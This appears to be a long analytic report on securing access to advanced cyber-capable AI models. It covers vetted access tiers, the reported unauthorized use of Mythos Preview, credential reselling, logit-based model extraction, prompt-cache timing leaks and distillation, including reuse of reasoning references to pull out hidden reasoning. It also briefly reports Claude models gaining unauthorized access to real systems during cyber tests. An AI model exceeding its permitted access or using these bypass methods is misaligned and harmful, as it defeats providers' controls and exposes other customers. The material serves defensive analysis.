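The comparison with other models shows that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing those models wouldn't. The government also had to consider whether the same technique, or a better version of it, could reach Mythos 5's special abilities, which the comparison can't rule out. It had to decide on 12 June, before anyone had tested this thoroughly, so a temporary restriction was easier to justify. But a restriction on every foreign national was likely to shut out far more people than the risk required.

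### Whether other models make the tiers pointless

Keeping help out of Fable 5 inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging jailbreaks that includes this idea. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could learn the technique. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do the same.

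This is a sensible way to test a particular answer, but a poor argument against the tiers as a whole. In Anthropic's own results from June, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the available goals on the exploit-writing test with 300 turns, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have gained a real advantage over someone using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

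That advantage won't last. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't enforce classifiers or suspend accounts. If the gap stays the same, open-weight models would reach Mythos 5's June level between October 2026 and January 2027. They could get there sooner, because the institute found that Mythos 5 performed about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview.

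The estimate covers only two models and depends on the test tasks. An open-weight model could catch up on common tasks while staying far behind on the hardest ones, which may matter most for a serious attack. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was similarly close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but far behind at writing exploits.

For the most advanced abilities, a tier like Mythos 5 can give defenders a lead of several months. If software companies use the restricted model to find and repair flaws during that time, attackers will find fewer when open-weight models catch up. Any flaws left unrepaired will still be there, and attackers will have a model that no provider can switch off.

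## Vetted access to cyber models: OpenAI's programme and the Mythos Preview breach

A restricted model gives defenders a head start only if the provider can identify them. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, security workers who prove their identity get fewer refusals. Anthropic limited access more narrowly in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations, but outsiders reportedly gained access on the first day.

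### Who gets into OpenAI's programme

Individuals and organizations can apply. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security work, the tasks they want help with and the workspace (company account) they plan to use. It also asks for "verification or trust information" and considers how much the applicant could contribute to other people's security. Approval isn't automatic, and a company can't get the most permissive model simply by signing a contract.

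It is unclear which documents an applicant must show. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI announced checks of government-issued ID. Most people still use ChatGPT without showing ID, so these checks must apply only to some kinds of access.

Verifying identity makes an account hard to replace, though it doesn't show what the person will do with an exploit. If every account needs a different verified person, the attacker with 20 accounts in the earlier example would have to recruit or impersonate 20 people. OpenAI also requires legal attestations from members, so it can hold them responsible if they lie.

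### What each level permitted in May

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- **GPT-5.5** had standard safeguards and was open to the public.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber** blocked fewer requests from verified defenders, who could use it to analyse malware or check that a patch worked.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** refused the least. It was for specialized work such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. At first, OpenAI offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

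OpenAI showed the difference between its access tiers with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The public model refused to write a working exploit but offered safer help, such as a program to find vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and carried it out on a test system.

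Verified members still couldn't get help with stealing passwords, hiding on a compromised system, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. The last restriction is hard to enforce, because neither OpenAI's identity check nor a server's address shows whether a member has permission to attack that server.

Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI largely has to take their word for it. The company acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission. One possible check is for the owner to place a code on the server before testing starts. This would work for a planned test of a website, but less well for an investigation that leads to unfamiliar machines.

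OpenAI didn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests. Only users at the top access level therefore had permission to use these abilities, though the public model largely had them too.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI replaced the two vetted levels with new tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safety classifiers and other system-level safeguards that block some cyber requests from the public. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cyber work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

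OpenAI tested how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, so the main thing separating Blue from Red is what OpenAI trained each model to refuse. People can sometimes get around such training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. Those tests may have used different requests, so we can't conclude that a Blue member would succeed 41% of the time, but a member who tried known jailbreaks could probably succeed much more than 2% of the time.

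With up to 300 turns each, Sol also did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. So Sol has some of the abilities that OpenAI reserves for Red, and uses them in some settings. Blue members who want to misuse Sol have more reason to worry that OpenAI knows who they are than that the model will refuse.

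OpenAI narrowed access again with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its risk framework. At this level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to Blue members later. The testers included the US government and companies already in Trusted Access, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them.

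According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review at launch but wouldn't create exploits. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so even users outside the vetted programme don't all get the same answers.

### Protecting a member's account

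A thief who takes over a member's account also gets the member's permissions. To make such takeovers harder, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. This setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys (OpenAI, *Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026).

With either method, the member's device keeps a private key and gives OpenAI a matching public key. At login:

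1. OpenAI sends the device a random challenge.
2. The device signs the challenge and the website's address with its private key.
3. OpenAI checks the signature with the public key.

Such logins resist phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into entering their credentials on a fake site, because a fake login page has the wrong address and can't get a signature that OpenAI would accept. A code sent by text message doesn't protect against this, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the thief can then enter it on the real one.

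The setting also turns off account recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore access. This removes the kind of path that hackers used against Meta. Members need a backup passkey or security key, and also receive recovery keys. OpenAI warns that someone who loses all of these may lose the account. A thief can still copy recovery keys, so members have to store them safely.

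Some passkeys sync between a person's devices, so they are only as safe as the account that syncs them. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who didn't comply would return to standard access. Yubico (2026), which sells the keys, described the requirement as covering all members, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to individual accounts. Under the rules OpenAI published in spring, organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing.

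### How outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it through Project Glasswing. Reports differ on how many organizations took part. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 others. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, gives a total of 40 companies.

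Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models.

To get in, the group reportedly needed the model's web address and the access of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the contractor as a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named others. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it knew about Anthropic's past practices from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

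Guessing an address shouldn't be enough to use a restricted model, and here it wasn't, because the group also needed the contractor's access. The system most likely recognized a valid contractor account but didn't check whether that account was allowed to use this model. If so, authentication worked but authorization failed, and only the secrecy of the address kept unapproved contractor accounts from using the model.

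A hardware security key wouldn't have prevented this, because the contractor could log in properly. Requiring separate permission for each person and model would have stopped the group, unless the contractor was entitled to use Mythos Preview. In that case, Anthropic would have had to prevent the contractor from sharing access.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It didn't confirm that the access had taken place, or how.

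This statement offers limited reassurance. Anthropic was trying to restrict use of Mythos Preview, and anyone who could use it in the vendor's environment already had the access Anthropic wanted to withhold. Anthropic also made the statement only a day after Bloomberg's report, which left little time to investigate.

The details about the contractor and the guessed address come from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on one unnamed person and documents. Dozens of articles repeating that account don't make it more certain. The best evidence is a live demonstration the group gave Bloomberg, which makes it very likely that the group could use the model at the time but doesn't establish how or when they got in. It is unclear how Anthropic's investigation ended or when the group lost access.

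Bloomberg's source claimed that the group didn't use the model for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided such requests to escape detection. If so, classifiers that detect attacks would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic or the vendor would have needed another sign, such as one account being active from several places at once.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He is right that 40 organizations include far more than 40 people. But the reported leak came through Anthropic's own contractor, so this route would not have appeared even in a full list of the partners' employees. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The incident makes that more plausible, but isn't evidence that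 it happened.

Evaluators are a particular risk because they often need models with few safeguards. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. The April incident differed in that people reportedly got into a partner's environment from outside.

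### Stolen and resold access: Storm-2139

An earlier case shows how outsiders can use a vetted customer's access without going through the login page. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, they then altered what the services could do and resold access.

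Microsoft named four alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In an amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) accused the defendants of breaking into its computers with stolen credentials and custom software. It sued under a US racketeering law and Virginia state law, seeking damages and a court order to stop them.

Someone who buys resold access never goes through vetting, because their requests appear to come from an existing customer. Checking that customer's identity more thoroughly wouldn't help. Google Maps keys had the same weakness.

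OpenAI bans members of Trusted Access from reselling their access or passing on requests for outsiders. It also tells organizations to use a separate workspace only for internal security work, which keeps outsiders from reaching the vetted tier by accident. If a bank used the same workspace for its security team and its public chatbot, the chatbot's users might also get the reduced safeguards.

OpenAI has a separate partner programme that lets security companies build its cyber models into products for their own customers. This can help a small business that would never apply for Trusted Access. But a partner's product is also another path to the model, so the partner has to make sure its customers can use the model only for the intended work.

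### What different credentials leave to the customer

A provider can reduce the danger of stolen secrets by tying access to something harder to copy. Each method still leaves the customer with work to do:

| Credential | What it ties access to | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Possession of the secret | Keep it secret and replace it after a leak |
| Hardware security key | A physical object | Stop people sharing access, and protect recovery keys and logged-in devices |
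| Company single sign-on | An employee's account | Require a strong login and remove people who leave |
| Workload identity | A program running in a particular environment | Control who can change the program and what it reads |

A security key shows that the person logging in has the key, and perhaps its PIN or the owner's fingerprint, but not who sends requests after login. A member can let a friend use the keyboard or write a program that passes on other people's requests. Malicious software on the member's computer may also steal the session token, which keeps the member logged in. OpenAI shortens sessions and alerts members to new logins. This limits how long a thief can go unnoticed, but a stolen token can still be used.

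Programs can't touch a security key, so they need another way to log in. OpenAI lets members use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the automated pipelines that test and release software. If a pipeline uses an ordinary API key, a thief who copies that key can bypass the hardware login, as Storm-2139 could.

With workload identity, the platform running the pipeline issues a signed, short-lived statement identifying the program. The model provider checks the statement and gives the program a token that may last only minutes. A provider can also issue a token that works only with a private key on the same machine, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. Neither method helps if an attacker can edit the pipeline, because the attacker's instructions would then run as the approved program.

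OpenAI also leaves much of the control over agents to customers. It advises them to keep security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, specify which systems an agent may test, and review its actions. These steps matter even when the user is approved, because an agent can make a mistake or follow instructions planted in the code it examines.

### Many verified defenders or a small group

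OpenAI's main argument for broad access is that attackers will soon have similar tools, so defenders need them first. A closed group excludes many people with systems to protect, including small companies that can't afford large security teams. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit such companies disproportionately hard.

A small group can still protect many others if its members maintain widely used software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, which helps everyone who installs the update. Giving the model to each of those users would have added much less protection. But a hospital with custom software may get little benefit until someone examines that software too.

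The case for a closed group is that it has fewer people who could leak access. If each of N people has an independent probability p of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for 40 people and 86% for 2,000. If stronger logins reduced p to 0.01%, the chance for 2,000 people would fall to about 18%. These probabilities are only illustrative, and leaks aren't independent, since one badly configured vendor can expose access for everyone it serves. Stronger logins also do little about people who share their access on purpose. Still, the example shows why a provider that wants to admit many more people has to make each person's access safer.

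OpenAI's and Anthropic's access restrictions differed less than The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* suggests. The article contrasts OpenAI's broader tiers with Anthropic's group of about 40 organizations, but OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to a small group at first. The models had similar abilities. In a simulated 32-step attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, too few attempts to show a real difference.

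The two companies' access policies later became more alike. OpenAI began with a small group for Astra, while Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to its cyber programme in October. Starting with a small group makes sense when a model is much more capable than those attackers can already use, as long as the group includes the people who can fix the most important software. As other models become similarly capable, excluding verified defenders gives less protection and does those defenders more harm, so the provider should widen access.

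## Shared model servers: what ordinary API access can reveal

The outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview needed a contractor's access, but an ordinary account is sometimes enough to obtain things a provider reserves for itself or another customer, because everyone's requests go to the same model and often to the same servers. Researchers have used normal API calls to measure parts of hidden models and to detect whether other customers had recently sent a particular text. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities by collecting millions of its answers.

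### How scores for words reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time. A token in this sense is a word or part of a word, not an access credential. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its log probability is

y_i = z_i − log(Σ_j e^(z_j)).

In early 2024, some APIs returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Some also accepted a logit bias, which let the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to make the model avoid a word.

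Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these two features to find a model's width, which companies often keep secret. The width, h, is the length of the hidden vector, the list of numbers that the model passes to its last layer. Models with more parameters are often wider. If g(p) is the hidden vector for a prompt p and W is the last layer's matrix of weights, the logits are

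z(p) = W · g(p).

W has one row for each token and h columns. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while a hidden vector usually has only a few thousand numbers, so the 100,000 logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose a model knows five tokens and has a width of two. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "fish", (2, −1) for "bird" and (1, 2) for "horse". If the hidden vector for the first prompt is (2, 1), the logit for "bird" is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. With hidden vectors of (1, 3) and (3, −1) for two more prompts, the logits are:

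| Prompt | cat | dog | fish | bird | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

A caller who sees only this table can work out that the third row is twice the first minus the second. The row from any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The table's rank, the number of rows needed to build all the others, therefore stays at two no matter how many prompts the caller sends, so the width is two.

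The APIs didn't return full rows like these. For the first prompt, an API that showed only the top tokens would leave out "dog". But if the caller adds a bias of 10 to "dog", its logit rises to 11 and it appears at the top. Its log probability is then 7 higher than that of "horse". Subtracting the bias gives −3, the true difference between their logits (1 − 4). In general, for a biased token i and an unbiased reference token R,

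z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

where B is the bias. By repeating this for other tokens, the caller can fill in the whole row.

Computers round their numbers, so in a real model the extra rows are never exact combinations of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the point where the remaining variation drops sharply to the level of rounding errors. They tested six open models whose widths they could check, and five estimates were within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757 because it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

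### What the method recovered from OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its commercial models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
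| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The request kept little secret, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

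The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage only up to an unknown transformation. In the toy model, doubling every weight and halving every hidden vector would produce the same logits, so no caller could tell the two versions apart. They also saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. They found no immediate practical use for what they extracted, and nobody can use it to run a copy of GPT-3.5.

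Still, a paying customer could have made every request. More careful permission checks on each call wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI had chosen to offer both features and the secret came from combining many permitted answers.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 to prevent the method or make it more expensive, and OpenAI has since retired the three models whose widths the researchers published. Researchers have since studied what else such outputs reveal. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a theoretical study of when someone could learn an entire model from queries, but it covers mathematical models much simpler than commercial chatbots.

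*What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the top 20 logits can reveal attributes of the input that the question wasn't about. Predictions of these attributes were better than chance but worse than with full access to the logits. This matters if an application shows users the model's logits but is meant to hide part of the input from them.

### How a fast reply can expose another customer's prompt

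Providers save computation by caching prompts. Before a model answers, it calculates intermediate values for each token in the prompt. In most modern chat models, these values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the server can store the values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second, so the second reply starts sooner.

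Suppose a law firm sends a model a long draft contract, and someone at a rival firm with an earlier copy sends the same opening pages from another account. If the two firms share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent that text. The rival may learn that the deal is still active without ever seeing the law firm's prompt or the model's answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers allowed this. They distinguish three arrangements: a cache for each user, a cache for each organization, and a global cache that all customers share. To test for a global cache, they used two accounts in different organizations and compared two sets of reply times:

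1. **Possible hits.** The first account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. The second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.
2. **Certain misses.** An account sent a new random prompt that nobody could have sent before.

They collected 250 times for each set. Without a shared cache, both sets should follow the same distribution. The test statistic is the largest gap between the shares of replies that have arrived by any given time:

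D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits that took no longer than t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for the misses. For example, if 60% of possible hits but only 10% of misses arrived within 0.3 seconds, D would be at least 0.5. The researchers reported caching only if chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tests. This is a very strict threshold, so false alarms are unlikely.

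Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven had a global cache, shared across organizations: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's global cache was on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Caches for its GPT-4o mini chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organization, as both companies' documentation said.

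The test can miss caches. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits, but the researchers found no difference in its reply times. Including DeepSeek, at least nine providers cached prompts, although DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate.

### How much an eavesdropper could learn

A fast reply only confirms a guess, so the attacker must already have most of the text. The signal became fairly stable at about 1,000 tokens but fell to chance as prompts got shorter.

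Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts token by token and couldn't. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single wrong token stops all later ones from matching. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own request may put the guess in the cache. The researchers thought attacks on standard forms might be easier, since only a name or a diagnosis might be unknown.

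More recent work suggests that the danger varies a lot between systems. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the leak's strength depends on the length of the shared text, model size, hardware and server load. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size, but they tested this on only one provider. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes several attacks, but in a simulation where a cache hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss takes 50. Timings measured over the public internet would usually be much noisier.

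Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as separating organizations' caches or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before publication. The count of seven is therefore out of date, and only a new audit would show how many providers share caches now.

Studies from 2026 examine companies that stand between customers and model providers. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits gateways, which give developers one API for many models. *KeyPooling* (2026) studies relays that send many customers' requests through a pool of the relay's own accounts. If a provider keeps one cache per organization, it may treat all customers of such a relay as one organization and let them share a cache. Those customers can then learn about each other, even though the provider has separated its own customers correctly. An MCP proxy with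 a single client ID similarly hides the differences between its users.

*KeyPooling* mainly uses the number of cached tokens that providers report for billing, which is much more precise than timing. Slowing down replies wouldn't hide that number.

### Copying abilities from answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same with answers from a public API, although providers' terms usually forbid this. The student can then learn some of the teacher's abilities, even though the competitor doesn't get the teacher's weights.

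The two uses are hard to tell apart because a request to fix a program looks the same whether a developer wants the program fixed or a rival company wants the answer as training data. Checking each request can therefore miss distillation, even though the strict definition of separation covers it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

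The alleged scale then grew. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic told two US senators in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven companies and gives totals for five:

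| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The figures in the table cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank how intensively each company used Claude. Alibaba's figures from June and September overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

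Blocking a company's accounts may not be enough, because it could still obtain other people's conversations with the model. Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought records of such conversations with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect them.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers as training data. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained passwords or surveillance records, so people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, were sending this data to an American company.

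### Hidden reasoning behind a reusable reference

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, because it is valuable for training. Anthropic's API withheld the full text and gave callers a reference it could use to retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation.

These references were meant to let Claude continue a conversation without showing the caller its reasoning. But they also worked in other conversations, so anyone holding one had a way to get the hidden text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and used them in new conversations to get Claude to write out the reasoning.

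With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to prevent new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning, which ties the reasoning more closely to its original conversation. The API enforces this rule, so it doesn't depend on Claude detecting a suspicious request. However, the rule applies only to new accounts, and a caller can still just ask Claude to explain its answer.

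### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It can see its own traffic, so its counts of exchanges are probably reasonable, but outsiders can't check who sent them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for stricter export controls on chips, so it has reasons to emphasize the threat.

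The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the students improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. A company might also have used many of the exchanges to grade answers or write software, as Anthropic says Zhipu and Alibaba did.

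The US government and OpenAI have made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot. These accusations add some support, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies.

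The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly to the February claims when TechInformed covered them in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba didn't answer a June request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who argued that distillation is common and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

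After the agencies' advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless" and accused the United States of double standards, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also called distillation a common practice worldwide, including in the United States. That is true, but it doesn't address the claim that the companies used false identities and stolen payment details.

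### What each remedy protects, and what it costs

Providers can remove a risky combination of features, separate customers' caches, limit how much each customer can ask, or run a separate copy of the model for each customer. None of these protects against all three problems:

| Remedy | Hidden parts of the model | Other customers' prompts | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature combination | Makes extraction more expensive | No effect | Little effect |
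| Separate caches | Little effect | Stops leaks through the cache | No effect |
| Limit volume | Slows extraction | Slows guessing | Slows collection |
| Separate instances | No effect | Stops leaks through shared servers | No effect |

A provider can let callers use either logit bias or log probabilities, but not both in the same request. Without log probabilities, a caller can still change the bias step by step and see when the chosen token changes. Carlini and colleagues found that having both features made their method about ten times cheaper. A method that cost $800 with both might cost about $8,000 with only one, which would discourage a student but not a large company.

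Removing logit bias would stop the method, but some developers use logit bias to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden words would preserve some of that control. A provider could also add random noise to the scores, but this would make them less useful to everyone.

A separate cache for each user stops customers from detecting each other's prompts through cache hits, but customers can still learn about the model from hits on their own prompts. Gu and colleagues could infer, by comparing prompts from a single account, that OpenAI's embedding model processed text in one direction, a detail OpenAI hadn't published. Preventing that would mean turning off the cache or hiding its effect on reply times.

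The extra computation from keeping separate caches depends on how much text customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning, but this is less true of agents. If 1,000 customers use the same coding agent through their own accounts, each request may start with the same 9,000 tokens of instructions, followed by 1,000 tokens of the customer's own text. For the customers' first requests alone, a server with separate caches would process the instructions 1,000 times, or 9 million tokens in total, instead of once with a shared cache, or 9,000 tokens.

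A provider could share only the instructions, which aren't private, but it would need a reliable way to tell them from customers' text. *Mirage* (2026) points out that such systems still deny honest users the benefit of caching for any text the systems classify as sensitive.

The provider can also keep the shared cache but delay fast replies. This still saves computing time, but customers lose the speed. *Mirage* notes that completely hiding the timing difference between hits and misses means making every hit as slow as the slowest misses, so some replies would take longer than with no cache.

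**Limiting volume.** At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have forced the campaign to use about 30,000 accounts. That would be an obstacle, but Anthropic had already seen one reseller run more than 20,000. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the campaign quickly moved to another. A limit that low would also stop many honest developers, since an agent can make hundreds of requests while working on one program.

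Anthropic also tries to link accounts that belong to the same organization, uses classifiers to detect distillation (including on Fable), and can ask suspicious users to verify their identity. These measures reduce privacy because the company has to compare requests and account details across customers. They also can't limit the use of conversations that a reseller has already recorded and sold.

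Giving each customer a separate instance, with its own copy of the model on its own machines, prevents other customers from learning anything from the cache or from how busy the server is. This is the strongest protection for customers' data and probably the most expensive. Suppose a model needs eight chips, and 20 customers each use it 5% of the time. If they never used it at the same moment, they could share eight chips. With separate instances, they would need 160, each idle 95% of the time. Real customers' use overlaps, so sharing saves less than this, but few small businesses could afford their own instance.

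Running separate instances doesn't protect a model from distillation, because each copy has the same weights and gives the same answers. To keep an ability from distillers, a provider has to either give the public a model that lacks it or reliably block the answers that reveal it. Anthropic says it hasn't seen distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's weights, so Fable 5's answers to ordinary questions may pass on some of Mythos 5's skill.

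Anthropic reports finding in its own research that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the conversations copied to train it contain little about either, but it gives no figures. If so, a classifier that blocks every dangerous question would only partly prevent those abilities from being copied. Still, Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.
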